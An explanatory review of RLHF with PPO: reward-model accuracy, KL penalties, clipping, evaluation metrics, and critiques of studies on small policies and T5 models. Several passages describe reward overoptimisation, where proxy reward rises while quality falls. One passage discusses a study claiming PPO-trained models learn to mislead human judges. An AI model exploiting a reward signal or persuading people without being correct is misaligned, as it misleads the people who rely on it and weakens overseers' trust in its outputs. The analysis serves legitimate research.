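# How Reward Model Quality Carries Over to Policy Quality When Small Language Models Are Trained with PPO

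## Reward models, PPO and how each is scored

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to assign a single score to an answer, given its prompt. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The best-known algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017.

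In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The method can greatly improve a small policy, which here means one with up to about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 models this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The reward model used to train that smaller version had 6 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the policy.

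Developers have to choose a reward model before the trained policy exists. They usually judge it by accuracy, the share of preference examples in which it scores the preferred answer highest. Their goal is a policy that gives good answers, but they can only measure the quality of those answers after training, by other means and on other text. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, cite three earlier papers in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily lead to stronger policies. Researchers disagree about how well accuracy predicts policy quality, and much depends on how training uses the scores.

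### Supervised fine-tuning

The process has three stages and starts from a base model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues that training on prompts with example answers, and each update raises the probability of those answers. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) built an open reproduction of an early OpenAI experiment. They fine-tuned open Pythia base models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 116,722 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for the policy, and an unchanged copy of it serves as the reference for measuring how far the policy drifts.

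Even at the SFT stage, loss on held-out text can be a misleading measure of model quality. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes through the examples. The models began to overfit by this measure after one pass, but further passes still improved both the reward model's scores and the human ratings.

### The reward model and its loss

The reward model usually begins as a copy of the SFT model. A small new output layer replaces the old one and produces a single number, which the program reads off at the end of the answer. To turn preferences into a training signal, most teams use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

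P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training then minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

"Chosen" is the answer the labeller preferred. The loss is 0.31 for a pair scored in the right order with a gap of 1, 0.69 for a tie, and 1.31 for a pair scored in the wrong order with a gap of 1. If labellers split 73 to 27 on some kind of pair, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, so in principle the size of the gap reflects how lopsided the preference is. Huang and colleagues found that their reward models were right more often where the gap was wider, but the percentages did not follow the formula closely.

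Only differences between scores matter here, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 5 to every score, for example, doesn't change any probability. Ouyang et al. and Huang et al. both use this freedom to shift the scores so that the human-written examples average 0.

### PPO

In the third stage the policy writes answers to a stream of prompts and the reward model scores them. This score is the proxy reward, a stand-in for human judgements that nobody could collect at such speed. PPO maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

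R = r(prompt, answer) − β × log( π(answer) / π_SFT(answer) )

Here π(answer) is the probability of the answer under the current policy and π_SFT(answer) is its probability under the SFT model. The log-ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the SFT model's. Suppose an answer scores 2.0, β is 0.05 (the value in Huang and colleagues' runs) and the log-ratio is 10, so the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to write this answer as the SFT model was. The penalty is then 0.5 and the reward is 1.5. Without a penalty, the policy soon produces text unlike anything in the preference data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. This leads to overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

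PPO also measures whether an answer turned out better or worse than expected. To do this, it trains another network, the value model, to estimate at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the outcome minus this estimate. If the value model puts a half-written answer at 0.5 and the answer ends up earning 1.5, the next token has an advantage of about +1, and the update makes that token more likely. Working implementations blend these differences over many tokens. In both of these projects the value model starts as a copy of the reward model, so a flaw in the reward model can enter training through both the scores and the value model's first estimates.

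Sampling answers is slow, so PPO makes several updates on each batch before it draws a new one. After the first update the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with a probability ratio: a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. (The KL penalty makes a different comparison, always with the SFT model.) Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited the effect of this ratio with a clipped objective, which PPO maximises:

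min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

A is the advantage and ε is the clip range, often 0.2. If a token has an advantage of +1 and its ratio has risen to 1.4, its term in the objective is clipped to 1.2. Raising the ratio further would not increase the objective, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If the advantage is −1, the same ratio gives an unclipped term of −1.4, so the gradient can still reverse the increase in a bad token's probability.

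On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where a random policy gets 0. Language models seem to need clipping much less. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues found that with models of about 7 billion parameters, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time and switching it off did no harm. Clipping limits the incentive inside the objective, not the ratio or the KL divergence itself, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. The policy can therefore still move far from the SFT model over many small updates, and in this set-up only the β term pulls it back.

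Many implementations also rescale the rewards, and *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) distinguishes two ways of doing so. Reward normalisation gives the reward model's scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (their typical spread) of 1. Reward whitening scales the per-token rewards in a batch, which already include the KL penalty, to a standard deviation of 1. Huang and colleagues' policies wrote shorter summaries with whitening, and a judge model picked those summaries less often, but policies with and without whitening did about equally well at equal summary length.

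### Best-of-n, RLOO, GRPO and DPO

PPO keeps up to four large models in memory at once: the policy, the SFT reference, the value model and the reward model. Experiments on reward models therefore often use an alternative that needs less memory.

Best-of-n samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without training the policy.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's score with the average of the others, so it needs no value model. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4.

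*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which also takes its baseline from the group and still needs a source of scores. GRPO subtracts the mean score of the whole group from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the answer with a score of 6 gets (6 − 3) / 1.87, or 1.6.

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces each answer's score with β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for that answer and the SFT model's.

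The training method can make a considerable difference even when the reward model stays the same. On Reddit summaries with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, Ahmadian and colleagues report that GPT-4, as judge, preferred the policy's summary to the reference in 67.6% of cases after PPO and 77.9% after RLOO with four samples per prompt. Their PPO may have been poorly tuned, since in a dialogue test with a 7-billion-parameter model its answers averaged under 17 tokens, against about 61 for RLOO. Still, a ten-point gap under one reward model is reason enough to check findings about RLOO or best-of-n before applying them to PPO.

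### How reward models get their scores

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing would score 50%. On average, Huang and colleagues' reward models scored 62.8% at 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion. Accuracy varied a lot between batches of labels, with the smallest model scoring 50.8% on one batch and 77.1% on another.

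People disagree with each other, which limits how accurately a reward model can predict their labels. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the labels of people in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of people outside it with 69.6%. The highest possible accuracy could still be well above these figures. If each labeller independently sides with the majority view at some fixed rate, that rate must be about 84% to produce 72.6% agreement, and a reward model that always predicted the majority view would also be about 84% accurate.

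Public benchmarks apply the same count to a shared set of pairs. *RewardBench* (2024) gives each prompt one chosen and one rejected answer, and people made or checked each choice. Its prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety. Many reward models scored close to 100% on some subsets, while the best models of the time reached only 60 to 70% on others, so an overall average depends heavily on the mix of subsets. Scores on the harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (also published as *RewardEval*), are about 20 points lower on average.

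Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the score gaps. If a reward model gives a chosen answer 2.0 and a rejected one 1.0, dividing all its scores by 100 keeps every pair in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. But the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.01, and the predicted preference for the chosen answer falls from 73% to barely above 50%. Under PPO with β at 0.05, a chosen answer with a log-ratio of 10 now earns 0.02 − 0.5 = −0.48 instead of 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The penalty is now much larger than the score, so training keeps the policy close to the SFT model.

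*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the policy that exactly maximises the penalised reward: multiply the SFT model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β at 0.05, a score gap of 1 between two answers multiplies their odds by e^20, or about 485 million, while a gap of 0.01 multiplies them by 1.22. PPO only approximates this optimum, but the two reward models still push it towards very different policies, despite their identical accuracy.

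Some set-ups avoid this problem. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it picks the same answer with or without the shrinkage. GRPO removes the shrinkage by rescaling the scores within each group, and normalising the scores before PPO has the same effect. Whitening does not restore the balance between score and penalty, because it rescales both together. None of these methods guarantees wide score gaps where they matter, among the answers that a given policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measure these gaps as reward variance.

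The other weakness of accuracy is that benchmark answers are off-policy, meaning that other models or people wrote them. During training, the reward model scores on-policy answers, which are sampled from the current policy. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the two kinds of text differ substantially. Because training keeps changing the policy, even a careful test on the SFT model's answers goes out of date.

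### How policies get their scores

Proxy reward is the easiest measure of a policy to obtain. It shows how well the optimiser has worked, but it cannot reveal a fault in the reward model, and it is useless for comparing policies trained on different reward models, since each has its own scale. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs at 1 billion parameters, the policies drifted to KL divergences of around 50 and 85. They still ended with higher total rewards than the other runs, even after KL penalties of about 2.5 and 4.25 points (β = 0.05). But their summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces, and GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred them to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

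Many experiments measure policy quality with a gold reward, which is the score from a separate reward model, often a larger one, that the experiment treats as the truth. In a typical design, the gold model labels the preference pairs, a proxy reward model learns from those labels, the policy trains on the proxy, and the gold model scores the result. The labels are cheap and consistent, and researchers can measure quality, as the experiment defines it, at every step of training, which would be very expensive with human judges. But the gold model is itself a trained network and can make mistakes. If it overrates long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers will score well. If the gold and proxy models share a base model or were trained on similar data, they may also share mistakes, in which case the experiment will make the proxy look safer than it would if humans judged the results.

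A judge win rate is the share of prompts on which a strong language model picks the policy's answer over a fixed alternative, such as a human-written one. It depends on the alternative and on the judge's preferences. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured PPO summaries more as they grew longer, and PPO's summaries were generally longer than the SFT model's. PPO stayed ahead when they compared summaries of similar relative length, so length explained only part of its lead. They could not tell whether longer summaries were better. Their 1-billion-parameter reward model also agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger reward models. A policy that learned faithfully from the small reward model would have learned preferences that GPT-3.5 did not share. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4's judgments against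 human judgments.

Human votes are the closest measure of what the training is for, but they are slow, expensive and noisy. They also reflect the judgment of the particular people who vote. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, these were about 40 contractors, who had to guess what the prompt writers had wanted.

Task benchmarks, such as sets of questions with known answers, remove most of the subjectivity from scoring, but they cover only part of what people use language models for. Ouyang and colleagues counted classification and question answering as about 18% of customers' use. The same policy can also do well by one measure and badly by another. Labellers preferred the answers of Ouyang and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but the smaller model did slightly worse than a plain GPT-3 of its own size on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

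When researchers have several reward models and a policy trained with each, they can measure the correlation between reward model scores and policy scores. Pearson's correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's coefficient applies the same calculation to ranks, so it measures whether better reward models tend to go with better policies, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. When there are few reward models, one or two of them can change either coefficient substantially. With five, a perfect match in rank gives a Spearman coefficient of 1, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.9, and swapping the best and worst lowers it to −0.6.

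## PPO on models of 70 to 410 million parameters

The policies described so far had at least 1 billion parameters. Below about 500 million, many developers use supervised fine-tuning or DPO instead of PPO because they expect PPO training to break down. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, looked for the causes of these breakdowns. They took five small models through all three stages (SFT, reward model, PPO) on each of three collections of text, for fifteen complete runs. Each run had its own reward model and the runs ended very differently, so the study gives some indirect evidence on how much a very small policy can gain from a reward model, although comparing reward models was not its aim.

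### How the runs worked

Three of the models are from the Pythia family (70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and two are from the SmolLM2 family (135 and 360 million). The texts are simple children's stories (TinyStories), news articles (CNN/DailyMail) and Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103). The policy continues a text from its opening. Haque and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 10,000 examples from one collection, with five passes through the data, and kept nearly all settings the same across runs.

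The preference pairs were made without human labels. The chosen text in each pair is an original passage, and a program made the rejected text by damaging a passage in one of three ways, each used equally often. Truncation cuts the text off halfway, usually in mid-clause. Shuffling puts the sentences in random order. Mismatching joins the prompt to a continuation from another example. Such labels cost nothing and are perfectly consistent, but a reward model can learn to tell these pairs apart without learning much about good writing. For the truncated pairs, it only has to detect a missing ending. A policy's answers differ in other ways, such as one story being dull and another contradicting itself, and the reward model gets no direct training on those differences.

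Each reward model started as a copy of the SFT model from the same run and trained for two passes over the pairs. A 70-million-parameter policy therefore learned from a 70-million-parameter reward model, whereas Ouyang and colleagues paired their 1.3-billion-parameter policy with a much larger reward model. A weak SFT model hurts its run in two ways, because both the policy and the reward model start from it.

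PPO then ran for 250 steps with 32 answers per step, a very short run of 8,000 answers in total. The test run in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used PPO program, used 1 million answers to train Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred the policy's summaries in 64.7% of cases after PPO, against 33.0% for the SFT model. The reward model came from Huang and colleagues' project, where reward models of that size averaged only 62.8% accuracy. A mediocre reward model can evidently improve a small policy a lot if training lasts long enough, so weak results after 8,000 answers are poor evidence of what the same reward models could achieve in a longer run.

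### Frozen adapters

Haque and colleagues identified three failures that can ruin PPO at this scale. One is purely a software fault. To save memory they trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds a correction made from two much narrower matrices, B and A:

W + (α/r) × B × A

Training changes only B and A, which together form an adapter. Their width, r, was 8 for the smallest model and 32 for the two largest. After SFT, the adapter holds everything the model has learned from the examples. In some versions of the standard software, passing this adapter on to PPO leaves its weights marked as non-trainable. PPO then runs without an error. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the program computes a loss, but the weights don't change.

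A frozen adapter is a plausible cause of this, and model size has little to do with it. According to *Models*, a manual page for Hugging Face's adapter library, the function that loads a saved adapter freezes it unless the user sets the option is_trainable. In *Missing trainable parameters in a loaded LoRA model*, a post on the company's forum, a user reloaded a 125-million-parameter model and saw the number of trainable parameters drop from 1,479,172 to 1,184,260 because the adapter was frozen. In *PPO Training does not improve SFT model outputs*, another user's 7-billion-parameter model had the same quality scores to six decimal places before and after PPO, though nobody in the thread established why. An experimenter who overlooked a frozen adapter could easily conclude that the choice of reward model makes no difference.

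The fix is to merge the SFT adapter into the original weights and attach a new adapter whose correction starts at zero. The policy then starts as an exact copy of the SFT model, and the new adapter can learn. Merging also ensures that the KL penalty compares the policy with the SFT model. Hugging Face's older PPO code gets the reference model for an adapter-based policy by switching off the policy's adapter. If the SFT adapter is still separate, switching it off gives the base model, and the penalty pulls the policy back towards how it wrote before fine-tuning.

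### Exploding probability ratios

Another failure involves bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by storing numbers less precisely. It has only 7 fractional bits, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. With models under 200 million parameters, Haque and colleagues saw PPO's probability ratios exceed 1 million in the first few updates, after which the program crashed. They blame cancellation, in which rounding errors make up much of the difference between two nearly equal numbers. The program computes the ratio as e^(difference between two log-probabilities), so it is exposed to this error when the two are close. They fixed this by running the whole PPO stage in float32, a 32-bit format with 23 fractional bits.

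Cancellation alone can't produce errors this large. A token with a log-probability of about −5 is off by at most 0.016 in bfloat16, and two such errors change the ratio by about 3%. A ratio of 1 million requires a difference of 13.8 between log-probabilities. Rounding at this last step could cause that only if the log-probabilities were in the thousands. A ratio of 1 million isn't strictly an overflow either, because bfloat16 can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10^38. The larger errors probably arose earlier, either from rounding errors that built up through the network's layers or from an update that had already damaged the weights. In the forum post *Unstable PPO training*, a user reports an average ratio above 2 × 10^15 with a 2-billion-parameter model, and changing the number format did not help.

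Better evidence that bfloat16 can ruin reinforcement learning comes from larger models. Training systems often use one program to sample answers and another to compute updates. The two programs use the same weights but round differently, so the policy being updated differs slightly from the one that produced the answers. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced unstable training to this difference. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with LoRA and a variant of GRPO, not PPO. Training collapsed after about 600 steps in bfloat16 but remained stable in FP16, another 16-bit format, whose 10 fractional bits give it steps eight times finer than bfloat16's. They also found FP16 more stable with a 14-billion-parameter model.

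Haque and colleagues define the ratio unusually, dividing by the SFT model's probability instead of the sampling policy's. Taken literally, with a clip range of 0.2, this means training would stop raising a good token's probability once it was 20% higher than under the SFT model, so the policy could hardly move in any number of steps. This is probably a slip in the notation. They built their system on TRL, a reinforcement learning library from Hugging Face, and its older PPO code computes the ratio using log-probabilities stored at sampling time. The SFT model enters that code only through the KL penalty. The two definitions coincide at the first update, when the current policy, the sampling policy and the SFT model are still the same.

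It is also unclear whether Haque and colleagues' KL target applies to each token or to the whole answer. The program raises β during training when the KL divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. They give the target as 6 per token. An older edition of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists 6 as the default, but the library sums the divergence over the whole answer before comparing it with the target. A target of 6 per token would hardly restrain the policy, because a typical token in its answers could be about 400 times as likely as under the SFT model. The results do not include the KL divergence that each run reached, which would have settled the question.

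### Collapse and the safeguards against it

In the remaining failure, the policy collapses into incoherent text. A few extreme scores from the reward model produce very large advantages, which push the policy towards answers that the SFT model would almost never write. Haque and colleagues added three safeguards. Their program rescales the scores in each batch and limits them to three standard deviations from the mean. It skips any minibatch in which the average ratio exceeds 5 (the library's default limit was 10). It also saves the trainable weights and restores them if an update produces infinite or undefined values.

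The restoring step catches only numerical breakdowns, so it misses a policy that writes nonsense while its weights remain finite. Rescaling gives the scores the same spread whether or not their differences are meaningful, so an uninformative reward model pushes the policy about as hard as a good one.

All fifteen runs finished, and none raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by more than 15%. But the evidence for the individual repairs is weak. Haque and colleagues compared three set-ups on Pythia-70M and TinyStories. With the adapter frozen, the reward didn't change. With the adapter unfrozen by hand and no reference model, training crashed in the first small batch. With the full set of repairs, training completed all 250 steps, but the reward fell by 0.075, which is no improvement on the frozen run. Because the set-ups differ in several ways at once, the comparison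 doesn't show whether the number format, the ratio limit or the reference model prevented the crash.

Faults in a training pipeline can also create an effect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) presented evidence that PPO makes models better at convincing people without making their answers more correct. In one experiment, a Llama 2 policy, far larger than the models in this section, answered questions about long stories. Researchers who later re-ran the code found that it cut each story off after 482 tokens, usually before the passage that contained the answer, and that the reward model never saw the story. The trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The researchers then gave the full story to the policy and the reward model, switched to a policy that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to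 72%, whereas the original policy had stayed at around 50%. When they restored the truncation in the new set-up, accuracy dropped considerably, but they still did not see reward rise while accuracy fell, so the new policy or the reasoning step must account for part of the difference. They repeated only one of the experiments and none of the trials with human judges. The original team replied that truncation is common and that they had withheld the story from one of their reward models on purpose, to imitate people without time to read it. That is a fair thing to study, but a reward model that cannot see the story can only reward arguments that sound right, so the result is weak evidence about PPO with a better-informed reward model.

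### Gains and losses in reward

The table gives each SFT model's perplexity, followed by the change in average reward after PPO. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Policy | TinyStories | CNN/DailyMail | Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 51.4; −0.075 | 70.3; −0.187 | 115.1; −0.062 |
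| SmolLM2-135M | 7.0; +0.226 | 18.8; −0.194 | 24.4; +0.015 |
| Pythia-160M | 13.5; +0.238 | 29.4; −0.198 | 53.5; +0.044 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 5.3; +0.724* | 12.7; −0.001 | 16.7; +0.272* |
| Pythia-410M | 6.5; +1.355* | 16.2; −0.259 | 25.4; −1.043* |

Three runs gained significantly, one lost significantly, and the other eleven showed no clear change. The sizes of the changes can't be compared between cells because each reward model has its own scale. For example, Pythia-160M's SFT answers averaged about −8.5 on every collection and Pythia-70M's about +6, but this difference is unrelated to the quality of the answers.

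Haque and colleagues also convert each change into a win rate, which does allow comparison. They did not count wins. They estimated the chance that a PPO answer outscores an SFT answer, on the assumption that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution:

win rate = Φ( change / √(σ_PPO² + σ_SFT²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and each σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For SmolLM2-360M on TinyStories, the standard deviations are 1.89 after PPO and 2.25 before, so the square root is 2.94. Dividing the mean score gain of 0.724 by 2.94 gives 0.246, which corresponds to a win rate of 59.7%. With 200 test prompts, the standard error is 2.94 / √200 = 0.208, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.32 to 1.13. Both the win rate and the interval match the published figures. The win rate is modest, and it is based on scores from the reward model used in training.

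These intervals account only for random sampling of the test answers. Each configuration was trained once, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown, and two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs went badly wrong while the others did not. If PPO had no effect at all, fifteen tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive in about half of such studies. The gain of SmolLM2-360M on Wikitext-103 has a p-value of about 0.02 and would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, but the other three significant changes would.

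### The perplexity rule

Haque and colleagues draw on these results to propose the "capacity-headroom hypothesis". They argue that PPO helps a small model if its SFT perplexity is below 20 and its reward model can distinguish good answers from bad, and that parameter count matters much less. Reward scores are reliable for a fluent policy because its text resembles the reward model's training data, but they are mostly noise for a clumsy one.

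The table partly supports this. Five of the eight runs with an SFT perplexity below 20 gained, including every run that gained more than 0.2. Two of the seven runs above 20 gained, by 0.044 and 0.015. Across all fifteen runs, Spearman's coefficient with win rate is −0.63 for SFT perplexity and only 0.19 for parameter count. But the relationship is not monotonic, as Haque and colleagues describe it. Pythia-410M had the worst result at a perplexity of 25.4, and Pythia-70M did better at 115.1.

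The three exceptions to the rule were all on CNN/DailyMail, where none of the five policies gained. SmolLM2-360M had a perplexity of 12.7 there, and its reward did not change. Pythia-160M was slightly less fluent on TinyStories, with a perplexity of 13.5, yet its reward rose by 0.238, though not significantly. Something about the news articles or their reward models seems to matter more than fluency. Sentence order may be a poor guide to quality in news, where paragraphs often stand alone, so the reward model may learn little from shuffled articles. Haque and colleagues suggest that human-labelled pairs might give a stronger signal on complex texts.

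However, an inaccurate reward model would not be enough to explain these runs, because PPO can raise the proxy reward even when the reward model scores answers inaccurately. In the CNN/DailyMail runs, and in Pythia-410M's loss on Wikitext-103, PPO failed to raise the score it was training on. The fault must therefore lie in the optimisation, which may have had too few steps, updates that were too noisy, or score gaps that were too narrow (low reward variance). For all five models, the SFT answers' scores did vary less on CNN/DailyMail than on TinyStories. But that variation includes differences between prompts as well as differences between answers to the same prompt, and only the latter can teach the policy which answer to prefer.

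The hypothesis could explain all this through its condition about the reward model, but Haque and colleagues never measured that condition separately. Without that measurement, anyone can blame the reward model after a failure below 20, so no result below 20 could count against the hypothesis.

The effect of fluency is also hard to separate from the effects of the collection, model size and reward model quality. Four of the five gains below 20 came from TinyStories, the easiest collection. Within TinyStories, the win rates from the smallest model to the largest were 48.6%, 53.0%, 52.8%, 59.7% and 59.9%, so size predicts them about as well as perplexity does. And since each reward model started from its own SFT model, a low perplexity may simply indicate a better reward model. Training Pythia-70M with Pythia-410M's reward model, and vice versa, would help separate these explanations.

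The exact threshold deserves little weight. No run had a perplexity between 18.8 and 24.4, so any cut-off in that gap fits the data equally well, and Haque and colleagues chose theirs after seeing the results. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which differs between the Pythia and SmolLM2 families. Haque and colleagues report the same perplexity figures in two places, but describe them as computed on the policies' own continuations in one and on reference texts in the other. Reference texts seem more likely. Pythia-70M's stories were the most repetitive of all, and repetitive text is usually easy to predict, so its perplexity on TinyStories would probably have been lower than 51.4 if it had been computed on those stories.

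Their practical advice is still useful because it is cautious. For a model with a perplexity between 20 and 50, they suggest improving the SFT data or using a wider adapter before trying PPO. Above 50, they expect PPO to achieve nothing.

### Reward compared with other measures

Haque and colleagues also scored the answers with two metrics based on word counts. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words an answer shares with a reference text, here the original continuation. Distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so repetitive text scores low. The figures before and after PPO for the four runs with significant changes in reward were as follows.

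| Run | Reward change | ROUGE-1 | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, TinyStories | +1.355 | 0.351 → 0.323 | 0.119 → 0.110 |
| SmolLM2-360M, TinyStories | +0.724 | 0.355 → 0.335 | 0.135 → 0.156 |
| SmolLM2-360M, Wikitext-103 | +0.272 | 0.206 → 0.141 | 0.227 → 0.310 |
| Pythia-410M, Wikitext-103 | −1.043 | 0.219 → 0.216 | 0.165 → 0.144 |

ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, fell in all three runs where reward rose. On Wikitext-103, SmolLM2-360M's ROUGE-1 fell by nearly a third while its reward rose. Pythia-410M had the largest drop in reward in the study, but its ROUGE-1 barely changed. On CNN/DailyMail, the same model's reward fell by 0.259 while its ROUGE-1 rose from 0.263 to 0.274.

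This doesn't prove that the policies got worse. ROUGE is most useful when good answers have much the same content, as in summaries. A story opening has many good continuations, and most share few words with the one in the dataset. An answer with a richer vocabulary will often match the reference less, and SmolLM2-360M's vocabulary on Wikitext-103 did become much more varied. But a policy that wandered off the subject or strung unusual words together would also raise Distinct-1 and lower ROUGE-1. Perplexity can't distinguish between these explanations if it was computed on the reference texts, because it then doesn't measure what the policies wrote. Haque and colleagues print one pair of stories, in which the SFT model gets stuck on a conversation about laundry and the PPO policy moves the plot along. This is weak evidence, because it is a single example from the run with the largest gain.

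The comparison with other companies' models has the same weakness. Haque and colleagues scored publicly available instruction-tuned models with their own reward models and report that their policies did better, but the PPO policies beat the best of these models in only three of six comparisons and lost all the ones on news. On TinyStories, SmolLM2-360M was already ahead before PPO, scoring 1.69 against 1.35 for its instruction-tuned version. The reward model had learned to score original TinyStories text above damaged text, so an advantage for a policy fine-tuned on TinyStories is to be expected.

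In all these comparisons, the same reward model trained the policy and scored its answers. Haque and colleagues report no held-out accuracy for any of the fifteen reward models, so their runs can't show which reward models were more accurate, or whether those produced better policies. They acknowledge that a full evaluation would need human preferences and practical tasks. The entire study took about 16 hours of GPU time, so it would take fairly little compute to repeat the runs, measure each reward model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own answers, and add an independent judge.

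## T5 models trained with reward models of different accuracy

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models, similar in size to Haque and colleagues' policies, with PPO using reward models of many different accuracies. They found that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. This went against the usual expectation; *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), for instance, had reported that the quality of the reward model directly sets the upper limit for the policy.

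### Three tasks and three sizes of policy

The policies were T5-small, T5-base and T5-large, with about 60, 220 and 770 million parameters. They answered questions from QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset that Wu, Hu and colleagues built from 5,301 ambiguous factual questions for *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). Each prompt contains a question and some Wikipedia passages, and the policy writes a long answer based on them. To provide training data for reward models, paid workers marked the errors in answers from a T5-large SFT model.

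QA-FEEDBACK uses three reward models instead of one. The relevance model checks each part of a sentence for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. The factuality model checks each whole sentence against the passages. Both classify text as "error" or "no error", so their accuracy is the share of correct classifications. Each sentence that passes the factuality check adds 0.5 to the reward and each one that fails subtracts 0.5, so an answer with three passing sentences and one failing sentence gets a factuality reward of 1.0. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score and is trained on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, so its accuracy is the usual share of pairs ranked in the right order.

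Chen and colleagues trained their reward models from Longformer, a small network that reads long texts, and saved checkpoints during training. The earliest relevance and factuality checkpoints came after 2 training steps, and the latest completeness checkpoint came after 5,730. They then ran PPO with different checkpoints and scored the resulting policies with three other reward models.

The paper reports that the best policy for every task and policy size came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. It presents these results as three-dimensional surface plots, without a table of scores, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was. The table below gives the reward models' accuracies and, for T5-small, compares training with the reward model that produced the best policy to training with the most accurate one.

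| Task | Accuracy of reward models | Accuracy of judge | Rewards from the best teacher | KL divergence under the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% | higher mean, wider spread | lower mean, lower variance |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% | higher mean, narrower spread | higher mean, lower variance |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% | lower mean, wider spread | higher mean, higher variance |

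Chen and colleagues argue that moderately accurate reward models give rewards better suited to each task. They suggest that generous, varied rewards encourage the policy to explore relevant answers, while stricter ones promote thoroughness. But neither the rewards nor the KL divergence shows a pattern that holds for all three tasks, and an explanation that changes with the task could fit almost any result. They also say in their discussion that the factuality model gives more varied rewards, but in their results they describe its rewards as less variable. A higher mean reward may come from a lenient reward model that passes more sentences.

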